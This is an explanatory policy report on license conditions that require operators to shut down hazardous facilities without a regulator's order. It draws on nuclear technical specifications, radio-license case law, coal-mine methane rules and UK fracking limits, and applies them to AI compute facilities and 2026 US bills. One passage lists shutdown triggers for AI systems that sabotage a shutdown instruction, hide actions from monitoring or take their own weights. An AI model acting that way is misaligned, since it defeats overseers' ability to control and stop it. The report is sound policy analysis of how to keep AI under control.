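# Self-executing shutdown duties in the licenses of hazardous facilities, and whether they could bind AI compute facilities

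## What a self-executing shutdown duty is

A self-executing shutdown duty is a license condition that requires an operator to shut down its facility in stated circumstances, without an order from the regulator. The fullest examples come from nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, attaches binding operating limits called technical specifications to each license. Many of these limits ultimately require the operator to shut down the reactor if they are not met.

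Suppose a reactor has two emergency diesel generators to power its cooling pumps if the grid fails, and one does not start in a routine test. Even if the reactor is running normally and no official knows of the fault, the operator now has a fixed time to repair the generator or shut the reactor down. This limit, called a completion time, applies to each required repair or shutdown step and normally runs from discovery of the problem. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum 2013), a Union of Concerned Scientists guide for citizens, gives illustrative limits of seven days for a reactor with one working generator and 12 hours for a reactor with none. Actual limits vary by plant. If the generator is still broken when the time runs out, the operator must shut the reactor down without waiting for an order from the NRC.

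### Orders, trips and duties

A regulator or court can also order a facility to stop. These shutdown orders are made case by case, so they can address a danger nobody foresaw, but they tend to be slow. An official has to learn of the problem, often from the operator, then gather enough facts to justify the order and answer for what the closure costs. The operator may dispute the facts or go to court. In the meantime, the facility usually keeps running.

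An automatic trip is equipment that stops a process by itself when a measured value crosses a set point. Engineers choose the set point in advance, and that is the only human decision involved. If pressure in a reactor rises past its set point, the protection system drives the control rods into the core before anyone in the control room has finished reading the alarm. A mechanical or human fault can delay a trip. For example, a sensor may have failed, the set point may be too high, or a technician may have bypassed the circuit and forgotten to restore it.

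Neither device does much about the broken generator. A standby generator has no effect on pressure or temperature in the core, so its failure trips nothing, and an official who does not know of the fault cannot issue an order. The self-executing duty exists largely for facilities that are running smoothly but have lost some of their protection. The regulator and the operator settle beforehand which losses matter and how long the facility may run with each. When a loss occurs, the operator only has to decide whether the condition covers it, because the consequence is already written in the license.

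That leaves the operator as the main source of delay. It may test too rarely to notice the fault, or notice it and argue that the generator still counts as working. It may also ask the regulator for enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce a license condition for a limited time. But if the regulator does nothing, the operator is still obliged to stop, whereas under a system of orders the facility would keep running.

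### The technical specifications and their parts

A license is the government's permission to operate, and it comes with conditions. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes technical specifications part of every reactor operating license, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) lists what they must contain. The applicant drafts them from its safety analysis report, the study of how the plant would behave in accidents, and the NRC approves them. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives a simple example in which the maximum coolant pressure used in the safety analysis, 1,325 pounds per square inch, becomes the limit in the specifications. The operator cannot then change that limit without the NRC's approval.

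A safety limit is a bound on a process variable, such as pressure, that protects the physical barriers holding in the radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down without waiting for an official's order, notify the NRC and work out the cause. The operator may restart the reactor only with the NRC's authorization.

The set points for automatic trips, called "limiting safety system settings", sit beneath the safety limits. Where a variable has a safety limit, the setting must trigger the trip early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, then, the trip or the analysis behind its setting has probably also failed, which may be why the rule for restarting is so strict. The wording is looser for an operator who finds that the automatic system does not work as it should. The operator must take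 "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown.

In day-to-day operation, the specifications constrain the operator mostly through limiting conditions for operation. A limiting condition is the minimum equipment or performance a facility must have to keep running, such as the two generators. When a reactor does not meet one, under § 50.36 "the licensee shall shut down the reactor or follow any remedial action permitted" by the specifications until it does. Repairing the generator within the seven-day completion time is a permitted remedial action. If the generator is still not repaired after seven days, the operator must shut down the reactor. Once the operator meets the condition again, § 50.36 does not require it to wait for permission to resume, whereas it does after a breach of a safety limit.

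Lochbaum works through a fuller case, the accumulators in the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors. These tanks of boron-treated water, held under nitrogen pressure, empty into the reactor if a large cooling pipe breaks. The limiting condition requires four accumulators. Three are enough to cool the core, but the accident analysis assumes that the water from one escapes through the break. The requirement applies only in certain operating modes. No accumulators are needed once the reactor is shut down and its pressure is below 1,000 pounds per square inch, so an operator who cannot repair them must bring the plant to that condition. This is an example of a safe state, the condition a facility must reach to satisfy the shutdown duty. A safe state is more exact than "off" and depends on which equipment has failed.

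Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections the operator must perform to show that it is within the limits. For the accumulators this means checking that the valves are open and that water volume, gas pressure and boron concentration lie within stated ranges. These checks can look like paperwork beside the duty to shut down, but the duty depends on them. A completion time normally starts at discovery, so a fault that nobody looks for may start no clock. (Section 50.36 also has categories for design features, such as construction materials, and for administrative controls, such as record-keeping.)

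### How the rule developed

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued § 50.36 in December 1968. At first each plant had its own custom specifications, and the NRC manual describes great diversity in their content and in how operators and inspectors read them. In the 1970s the NRC began to issue standard specifications for each type of reactor. From 1969 on, however, the specifications came to include nearly every operating requirement, partly because nobody had defined what belonged there, according to the NRC's account in the Federal Register (1995), the government's official journal. Applications to amend them grew several-fold. The NRC concluded that the volume had diverted its staff and the operators from more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety". In 1982 it proposed splitting the specifications into two classes and keeping only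 one in the license, but it had trouble defining the line between them and postponed the proposal. It issued interim criteria in 1987, rewritten standard specifications in 1992 and a final policy statement in 1993.

The rule of July 1995 turned that policy into law. It requires a limiting condition for any item that meets at least one of four criteria. In plain words these cover:

- instruments that show the control room a significant deterioration of the reactor's coolant boundary;
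- a variable, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point;
- equipment on the main path for limiting the harm from such an accident;
- anything else that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of how likely each chain of failures is) has shown to be significant for public health and safety.

Operators with older licenses could use the criteria to move any requirement that did not meet them into documents the operators control. This history is a reason to limit the number of triggers in any new duty of this kind. The NRC could not measure the harm from overlong specifications, so the case for fewer triggers rests on the agency's judgment, but by then it had watched operators and inspectors work with such specifications for a quarter of a century.

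In September 2024 an industry task force on technical specifications and two groups of reactor owners petitioned the NRC to go further, according to the Federal Register's *Technical Specifications for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2024). Under their proposal, items that meet the second or third criterion would need a limiting condition only if a risk assessment also showed them to be significant. The petitioners would also delete the separate category for automatic settings. They argue that the standard specifications have already merged it with the limiting conditions for instruments, and that the industry and the NRC have disagreed about what counts as such a setting. The NRC still listed the petition as open at the end of July 2025.

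### The rule in 2026

Section 50.36 was last amended on December 30, 2024, according to the Code of Federal Regulations as of July 9, 2026. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale. One result is the NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. In this part of the code, the rule would amend § 50.34 and § 50.46 but nothing between them, so § 50.36 would stay the same.

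In October, the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants for reactor licenses draw on earlier authorizations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The agency says the rule changes no underlying requirement that applicants must meet, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A second final rule, on contested hearings, appeared on November 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Neither rule seems to affect the shutdown duty, and there is no sign that the NRC amended § 50.36 between July and December 2026. A drafter who wants to copy the section's wording should still check the current text, because so much of the surrounding code is changing.

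The NRC has also written the duty into Part 53, its newest licensing framework, which is an alternative set of rules meant to suit reactor designs of any technology. The law firm K&L Gates dates the NRC's affirmation of the final version to March 25, 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, a licensee that does not meet a limiting condition "must shut down the plant" or follow permitted remedial action. This wording is almost identical to that of § 50.36. But § 53.710 has "operating limits" in place of safety limits, and it does not expressly require a shutdown when one is exceeded. It also has no category for automatic settings.

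### Beyond reactors

A self-executing shutdown duty can apply to facilities that do not run a nuclear chain reaction. Section 50.36 covers plants that reprocess spent fuel, and Power Magazine reports that a current NRC proposal would require technical specifications for reprocessing plants that qualify as production facilities. A separate NRC rule, *§ 76.87 Technical safety requirements*, takes the same approach to uranium enrichment. The NRC wrote it for the plants of the United States Enrichment Corporation, which operated under a certificate instead of a license, and its topics include chemical safety and fire prevention as well as radiation. The NRC last reviewed its online copy in 2017, so the rule shows what such a duty can look like but may not reflect what binds plants today.

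| Facility | If the operator exceeds a safety limit | If the operator does not meet a limiting condition | Restart after a safety-limit shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor (§ 50.36) | Shut down the reactor | Shut down the reactor or follow permitted remedial action | Only with the NRC's authorization |
| Reprocessing plant (§ 50.36) | Take the specified corrective action, or shut down the affected part or, if required, the whole process, unless that would further reduce the margin of safety | Shut down that part of the operation or follow permitted remedial action | Only with the NRC's authorization |
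| Enrichment plant (§ 76.87) | Take the corrective action in the response procedures, or shut down the affected part, unless that would increase the risk to the public or plant staff | Shut down that part of the operation or follow permitted remedial action | The section has no authorization requirement |

The rules for enrichment and reprocessing plants differ from the reactor rule in two ways. First, because these plants consist of many process steps, operators may stop just the step that has gone wrong instead of the whole plant. Second, operators are excused from a safety-limit shutdown that would make matters worse. The reactor rule has no such exception, evidently on the premise that a shut-down reactor is safer than one that has exceeded a limit. Anyone writing a shutdown duty for another kind of facility has to ask whether shutting down is safer there too.

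### AI compute facilities

An AI compute facility is a data center, or a group of linked ones, with enough AI chips to train or run frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Its workloads are the computing jobs those chips run, such as training a model or answering users' requests. Some of the conditions that make a self-executing shutdown duty useful at a reactor seem to hold at such a facility too. The site is large and fixed, and it has an identifiable operator who will usually know of a fault well before any official does. Some AI bills rely on agency orders, but a workload can do a great deal in the time an agency needs to prepare one. The comparison is weaker on the technical side. Reactor engineers can derive a pressure limit from an accident analysis, but it is far from obvious what to measure to set a comparable limit for a workload. It is also uncertain whether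 any jurisdiction, as of December 2026, licenses AI compute facilities for the computing they do. Data centers need ordinary permits, for construction and often for the exhaust of their backup generators, but no license with a self-executing duty to stop the workloads is publicly known.

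## Making the duty binding without a further order

A shutdown duty can work without an order only if it already has legal force when the trigger occurs. In US nuclear law that force comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 101 forbids anyone to use a reactor except "under and in accordance with a license", so an operator may run one only within the license's terms. Section 182a requires the applicant to state technical specifications, including the specific characteristics of the facility and any other information the NRC requires by rule to judge whether operation will adequately protect public health and safety, and makes these specifications "a part of any license issued". That clause turns the limits on generators and accumulators from an operator's statements about its plant into terms of its license.

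Section 234 of the Act lets the NRC fine a licensee for violating any term or condition of its license. The statute sets a maximum of $100,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have more than tripled, and counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

Suppose the seven days for the broken diesel generator run out, then the hours the license allows for shutting the reactor down, and the reactor is still producing power. The operator is in breach from that moment, even if no official has told it to stop.

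### Why a condition differs from a suspension

It is harder for an agency to stop a licensed facility by its own decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, 5 U.S.C. 558(c), before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must normally give the licensee written notice of the facts that may warrant the action and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency may skip both steps if the licensee acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A regulator facing a plainly dangerous reactor can therefore act at once, but it has to decide that the exception applies, often on incomplete facts, and it may have to defend that decision in court.

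Under a self-executing duty, the operator keeps its license throughout the shutdown, without any suspension by the agency, and restarts under the same license once it has repaired the generator. The shutdown doesn't take away any permission the operator had, because the license never allowed it to run indefinitely on one generator.

Courts have accepted a similar argument about radio licenses. The clearest case is *P & R Temmer v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency decisions. Two companies, P & R Temmer and AAT Electronics, held licenses from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for mobile radio systems with twenty channels each. Both had chosen to build in stages, on the condition that they fill the first five channels to 70 percent of capacity, or 350 radio units in use, within two years.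 AAT had 62 units in use and Temmer had 75. The FCC took the other fifteen channels from each company by letter, without a hearing.

The companies argued that the FCC had modified their licenses, which under section 316 of the Communications Act would have entitled them to a hearing first. The court disagreed. An agency modifies a license when it substantially affects an unconditional right, and the companies never had such a right to those fifteen channels. Judge Robert Bork wrote for the court that "[a]cceptance of a license constitutes accession to all such conditions."

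That principle carries over to a shutdown duty fairly well, but the decision is narrower than it looks. The court interpreted section 316, did not mention 558(c), and did not rule on an automatic condition. The companies had signed a form warning that the FCC "may" reassign unused channels at its discretion, and the FCC had to send a letter to do so. By the time of the appeal, the FCC had adopted a rule under which the extra channels cancel automatically, but the court upheld the FCC's action on other grounds and did not address that rule.

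The facts were also unusually simple, since they required only a count of radios. Engineers may disagree about whether a generator that starts slowly still counts as working, and a court may be less willing to skip a hearing when the breach is in dispute. In practice, the FCC can also reassign a channel by itself, whereas only the operator can safely shut down a reactor.

Two later rulings come closer to a condition that takes effect without a further order. One is the D.C. Circuit's *Morris Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), a short unpublished judgment and so a weaker precedent. The license required the company to build its facilities within a year, and when it did not, the court held that the license had ended "by operation of law", even though the only warning was the condition itself. The court still sent the case back because the FCC had ignored the company's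 request to waive the deadline, and a regulator must answer such a request even when the license ends automatically.

In *Peninsula v. FCC* (D.C. Circuit, 2003), a company had accepted a condition in 1997 requiring it to give up certain licenses, but tried to comply and failed. When the FCC ordered it in 2000 to divest within 30 days, the company challenged the condition. The court held that the order only enforced the 1997 condition, and that the challenge came more than two years too late. On this reasoning, an operator that thinks a shutdown trigger is unreasonable has to contest it when it receives the license, rather than years later when the trigger applies.

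The wording of a condition matters as much as its place in the license. The wording in *Temmer* left the outcome to the agency's discretion, but an FCC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) ends a special temporary authority, a short-term permission to transmit, "without specific Commission action" if the holder breaks its terms. The drafter of a self-executing shutdown duty would want language like the FCC rule's, which uses "must" instead of "may" and states expressly that no order is needed.

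### Does the duty still need an enforcer?

A skeptic could fairly say that no legal condition executes itself. If the operator overlooks the fault or argues that it doesn't count, the facility keeps running until somebody notices. In *Morris*, the license had lapsed by law, but nobody acted as though it had. The FCC did not tell the company about the lapse until several years later, after it had renewed the license, and the company said it had built its facilities in reliance on that renewal.

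A self-executing shutdown duty changes what the regulator has to prove. To justify a shutdown order, an agency generally has to show that the facility is dangerous, which means making a forecast and defending it against an operator who knows the plant better. When the agency punishes a breach of the duty, it has to show that the triggering event occurred, that the time ran out and that the facility was still running, because the argument about danger took place years earlier, when the agency approved the license.

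A self-executing duty also makes the operator liable sooner. An operator that has to shut down only when ordered risks little by waiting for the agency to find out. Under a self-executing duty, it is in breach as soon as it misses the deadline, and each further day is another violation, even if the regulator does not yet know. This gives the operator a reason to stop before it is caught, although how strong that reason is depends on the likelihood of detection.

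Whether an operator complies also depends on the size of the penalty. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, well above the NRC's maximum daily fine for a single violation, so an operator that considered only the fine might keep running. But the NRC can also revoke the license of an operator that breaks its terms, and the plant's future earnings depend on that license. The duty therefore still needs an enforcer, but the enforcer can act later and has much less to prove.

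### The 2026 proposals

American AI law has no comparable duty. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including users the order did not cover, and did not restore full access until July 1. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes the order as an export-control directive that the government never published and whose legal basis it did not state. He cites an Axios headline according to which Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. An order can evidently be quick when the government is willing to act before it explains its reasons.

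Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

Several proposals before Congress would give the government a clearer power to stop AI models. The three with the most detailed public terms would require a developer to stop only when ordered, so their shutdown duties would not be self-executing.

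| Regime | Who decides on the stop | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor license, for comparison | Nobody; the license already requires it | The reactor does not meet a limiting condition, and the time for repair has run out |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
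| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A loss-of-control incident, or unintended AI conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The harm would have to come from the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

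Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the risk were too imminent, much as under 558(c). At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. If officials do nothing, the order therefore lapses and the model can run again, whereas a reactor has to shut down when the time limit in its license's technical specifications runs out.

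The bill could come close to creating a self-executing duty by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers risk thresholds, incident response and decisions on deployment and internal use. A developer that promised in its framework to halt a model at a stated threshold would have to do so without an order, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The developer would choose the threshold, subject to minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. Reactor operators also draft their own specifications, but the NRC has to approve them. The summary describes outside audits and assessments of the AI frameworks, but no government approval.

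Another part of the Act would make the emergency power the exclusive means by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might bar a federal agency from writing a shutdown condition into a data center's license on those grounds. A condition based on something else, such as failed monitoring equipment, would be more likely to be allowed.

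Critics of the bill think the government's power to act comes too late. The bill lists four kinds of incident that developers must report. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of them require no harm, yet the government could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have tools for closing gaps in risk mitigation before a catastrophe is imminent. A reactor's limiting conditions do roughly this, since they apply as soon as a layer of protection is missing.

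In November, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would require a developer to stop without an order.

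Under Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, the government would need a court order to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's reporting, describes independent evaluators who would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is also further from a self-executing duty, because an evaluator, the department and a judge would each have to act before the developer had to stop, and the judge would have to make a finding about a disaster that had not yet happened.

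The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a wider set of triggers, some of which require no harm. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or gained unauthorized access to its own model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin by restricting access or cutting computing power.

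The bill would also require companies to maintain the ability to shut their models down, a duty that needs no order. It would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for a company without a working kill switch, and up to $20 million a day for one that defies a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The kill switch requirement looks like half of a limiting condition. It specifies equipment a company must have, but a company whose kill switch failed would apparently face a fine and could keep the model running. A reactor operator without its required equipment has to repair it within the allowed time or shut down.

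In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who triggers them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. The Lieu–Moran bill names the official who decides, but leaves much of the rest to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, which would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

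Other efforts are less developed. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for AI developers to design against catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They were also discussing a government power to block releases, with companies able to challenge those blocks in federal court. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November, but the outline itself imposes no duties. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

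### What an AI statute would need

A license condition could bind an AI compute facility only if a statute made it unlawful to run the facility without a license. An executive order is unlikely to be enough. Perez notes that the section on frontier models in Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing for developing new models. The nearest proposal in Congress is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would condition deployment of the largest models on participation in a federal testing program and fine violators daily, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That requirement would work something like a license for the model, but it would not create a license for the building or its chips to which a shutdown duty could be attached.

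The statute would also have to define the licensee. A reactor has one licensed operator who controls the rods. At an AI compute facility, one company may own the building, another run the chips and a third own the model. The FRONTIER Act regulates whoever trains a model, and the Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a model and sell access to it, so a company that only rents out chips could fall outside both. Perez would impose duties to maintain the ability to halt an AI agent at every site where someone has that ability, and would extend emergency orders to the infrastructure. The best licensee is probably the company that can cut off the workloads. The statute would then have to override any customer contract that forbids the company to do so.

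The agency would need the power to attach conditions, including technical ones, to a license before the facility starts operating. The reasoning in *Temmer* depends on the licensee having accepted the condition with the license. If the agency first granted an unconditional license and added a shutdown duty later, it would be changing a right the operator already held, and the operator could demand any hearing the statute provides for such a change. For data centers that are already running, Congress could set a date by which they must obtain a license that includes the duty from the start.

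Finally, the statute would need penalties for breaking the condition itself. The FRONTIER Act's largest fines, up to $10 million per violation per day, are for violations tied to the emergency orders. That maximum would exceed the daily revenue of the smallest companies in the bill's highest tier, which begins at $5 billion in revenue over 36 months, or about $4.6 million a day. But a company with annual revenue above $3.65 billion would earn more in a day than the maximum fine for one violation. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million fine is heavier for the smallest companies it covers, whose revenue from the technology would be about $1.4 million a day. A fine for running past a shutdown deadline would have to exceed what the operator earns by running and accrue from the missed deadline, whether or not an official had noticed.

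## Choosing the conditions that trigger a shutdown

A shutdown duty needs a trigger, the fact that sets it off. For US reactors, the triggers come from the safety analysis report, in which the applicant calculates whether the barriers around the radioactive material would hold in a set of accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe. Each calculation relies on assumptions about the plant, such as how much water the emergency tanks hold, how fast a pump starts and how much power the reactor is producing when the pipe breaks. If the plant no longer matches those assumptions, the calculation no longer shows that the barriers would hold, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The license therefore turns the important assumptions into limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant must also submit a summary of the reasons for these limits, but the reasons do not become part of the technical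 specifications.

### The four criteria

A safety analysis rests on far more assumptions than a license could usefully turn into triggers. In 1995 the NRC adopted four criteria for deciding which items need a limiting condition.

- Criterion 1 covers instruments that warn of damage to the reactor's coolant boundary, such as a monitor that picks up coolant leaking from a pipe. A small leak can come before a large break, so an operator that loses the monitor may lose its warning.
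- Criterion 2 covers the starting points of the accident analysis, such as the volume of water in an accumulator. The tank and its valve may be in perfect order, but if the tank is half empty, the reactor would go into the accident in a worse state than the analysis assumed.
- Criterion 3 covers the main equipment for limiting the harm from an accident, such as an emergency diesel generator.
- Criterion 4 covers anything else that experience or risk assessment has shown to be significant. The NRC named four systems that qualify. One is standby liquid control, which pumps a neutron-absorbing solution into the reactor if the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction.

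The NRC's Federal Register notice traces the criteria to two aims that the Atomic Energy Commission set out in 1968, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. The generator helps limit the consequences, and the leak monitor mainly helps prevent accidents, by alerting the operator when one has become more likely.

### Dangerous values and lost safeguards

A safety limit is a dangerous-value trigger, which requires the operator to shut down when a variable such as pressure has already reached a dangerous level. Most limiting conditions are lost-safeguard triggers, which apply when a safeguard is missing but the reactor is otherwise running normally.

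The second kind allows an earlier stop. Suppose an operator finds on Monday that both of a reactor's emergency generators are broken, and on Thursday a storm cuts off the grid. A duty based only on pressure or temperature in the core would not require a shutdown until Thursday, after the cooling pumps had lost power. Under Lochbaum's illustrative 12-hour limit for running a reactor without a working generator, the operator would have shut down by Tuesday. By Thursday the fuel would be giving off less than a tenth of the heat it gives off just after a shutdown. The operator would still have to cool it, but would have much more time to find another source of power.

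A lost-safeguard trigger also requires less foresight, because the duty depends only on the state of the generators and nobody has to estimate how likely the storm is. But it covers only the safeguards somebody thought to list. A dangerous-value trigger can catch a problem nobody foresaw, since high pressure threatens a pipe whatever caused it. This is a good reason for a license to include both triggers.

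The drawback of stopping earlier is that the storm usually does not arrive, and the operator has shut down a reactor that would have run safely. Shutting down also carries some risk, because the changes in power, pressure and temperature can themselves go wrong. In 1995 the NRC expected a shorter list of limiting conditions to improve safety, partly because reactors would go through fewer unnecessary changes of this kind.

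One commenter on the rule disagreed, warning that removing items from the specifications might weaken enforcement and make operators less attentive. The commenter also found it curious that an industry and an agency that claim to quantify nuclear risk could not quantify the harm from overlong specifications. The NRC admitted the uncertainty but went ahead. Its argument about upsets seems stronger than its argument about distraction, since forced shutdowns can at least be counted.

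### Methane in coal mines

The shutdown rules for US coal mines mostly use dangerous values as triggers. Methane seeps out of coal and can explode once it makes up about 5 percent of the air, and an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. The limits below are federal regulations, not license terms, but they resemble a self-executing shutdown duty because the mine operator must act on the reading without waiting for an inspector's order.

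| Methane level | Where | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Working places and the air flowing in to them | The operator switches off electrical and other mechanized equipment in the affected area, adjusts the ventilation at once and allows no other work there until the level falls below 1.0% |
| 1.5% | The same places | The operator also withdraws everyone except a few people, such as those needed to fix the problem, and disconnects electrical equipment at the power source |
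| 1.0% | At a methane monitor on a machine | The monitor gives a warning signal |
| 2.0%, or a monitor that is not working properly | At a methane monitor on a machine | The monitor shuts the machine off automatically |

Section 75.323 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Actions for excessive methane*, sets out the duties to switch off equipment and withdraw people. Section 75.342 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Methane monitors*) contains the rules on monitors. At 1.0 percent methane, a person has to notice the warning and cut the power. If nobody does and the gas keeps building up, the machine shuts off automatically at 2.0 percent, still well below the level at which methane explodes.

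The rule for a faulty monitor is a lost-safeguard trigger. Without it, a crew could keep cutting coal with a faulty monitor and assume that no alarm meant clean air. Section 75.323 also lets monitoring systems that cannot ignite the gas stay on when the operator cuts the power, so the crew can still tell whether the air is improving.

A mine with stronger protection can also have a later trigger. For some of the air flowing out of a working section, the operator must normally adjust the ventilation when methane reaches 1.0 percent, then cut the power and withdraw people at 1.5 percent. The first step is not required if the operator moves at least 27,000 cubic feet of air a minute, monitors the methane continuously with an alarm, and keeps spreading rock dust, which makes coal dust harder to ignite. The regulation lets an operator replace one safeguard with others, but only on terms fixed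 in advance.

### The traffic light for shale gas

UK regulators had to choose a shutdown trigger for a hazard more than two kilometers underground. Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping fluid into shale at high pressure to crack it and release gas. The cracking always causes tiny tremors, but if the fluid reaches a fault, the fault may slip and cause a much larger one. In 2011, fracking at Preese Hall in Lancashire caused a tremor of local magnitude 2.3, on a scale where each whole step means ten times as much ground movement. The government halted fracking for over a year and then introduced a "traffic light" system.

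The traffic light is green below magnitude 0.0, and pumping goes ahead as planned. From 0.0 up to 0.5 it is amber, and the operator continues with caution, possibly at a lower rate, according to the regulator's graphic in *Managing onshore induced seismicity* (2021). At 0.5 it turns red, and the operator must immediately suspend injection, reduce the pressure and watch for further tremors, under the Oil and Gas Authority's *Consolidated Onshore Guidance Compendium* (2017). The operator writes these steps into a fracturing plan, which the authority approves before it lets the operator complete the well. That makes the traffic light closer to a license condition than the mine rules are.

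The authority chose magnitude 0.5, which harms nobody, because it is far below what people would feel at the surface but above what the cracking of the rock should produce. A red light therefore suggests that something other than the planned fractures may be moving. It can also lead an operator to stop pumping without an order. The Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update* records that on December 14, 2018, the operator, Cuadrilla, suspended pumping for at least 18 hours after a magnitude 0.9 tremor at the site, near Blackpool.

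The low limit disrupted Cuadrilla's work. At the first well, the company completed only two of 41 stages (separate injections along the well) as designed, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Cuadrilla called the limit "uniquely low" and asked for a technical review. *High-Resolution Imaging of the ML 2.9 August 2019 Earthquake in Lancashire* (Kettlety, Verdon and colleagues, 2020) describes the thresholds as the most conservative in the world for fracking or comparable work. Two of the paper's five authors worked for Cuadrilla, but the paper reports in detail how the system failed to prevent a damaging tremor at the company's second well.

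#### August 2019

Cuadrilla began the main fracking of that well on August 15, 2019, with about 45 stages planned. The first five caused nothing above the amber level. On August 21, a magnitude 1.6 tremor occurred about four hours after the sixth stage, and one of magnitude 1.0 followed the next day. These tremors turned the light red, and Cuadrilla had to pause for at least 18 hours, according to *Geomechanical Interpretation of Induced Seismicity at the Preston New Road PNR-2 Well* (Verdon, Kettlety and Kendall, 2020), a study commissioned by the regulator.

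Cuadrilla resumed fracking on August 23. A neighbor of the site told DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site that covers onshore oil and gas, that residents were surprised it restarted so soon. The company had made the seventh stage mild, with less fluid and a thicker mixture, to keep the cracks away from the area where the larger tremors had started. It used under a fifth of the permitted volume and pumped at half the permitted rate, according to official logs described in DrillOrDrop's *Cuadrilla fracked seven times before record-breaking tremor* (2019).

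No tremor above magnitude 0.0 occurred during that pumping. One of 1.1 came in the evening, and one of 2.1 late the next day. In its *Statement on Saturday's micro-seismicity* (2019), Cuadrilla pointed out that it had not been fracking at the time and said that minor ground movements of this level were "to be expected". There were no tremors on August 25, according to DrillOrDrop's *PNR tremor tracker 2019* (2019). At 8:30 a.m. on August 26, a tremor of magnitude 2.9 struck, the strongest that fracking had caused in the UK. Cuadrilla had stopped pumping 62 to 72 hours earlier, according to DrillOrDrop.

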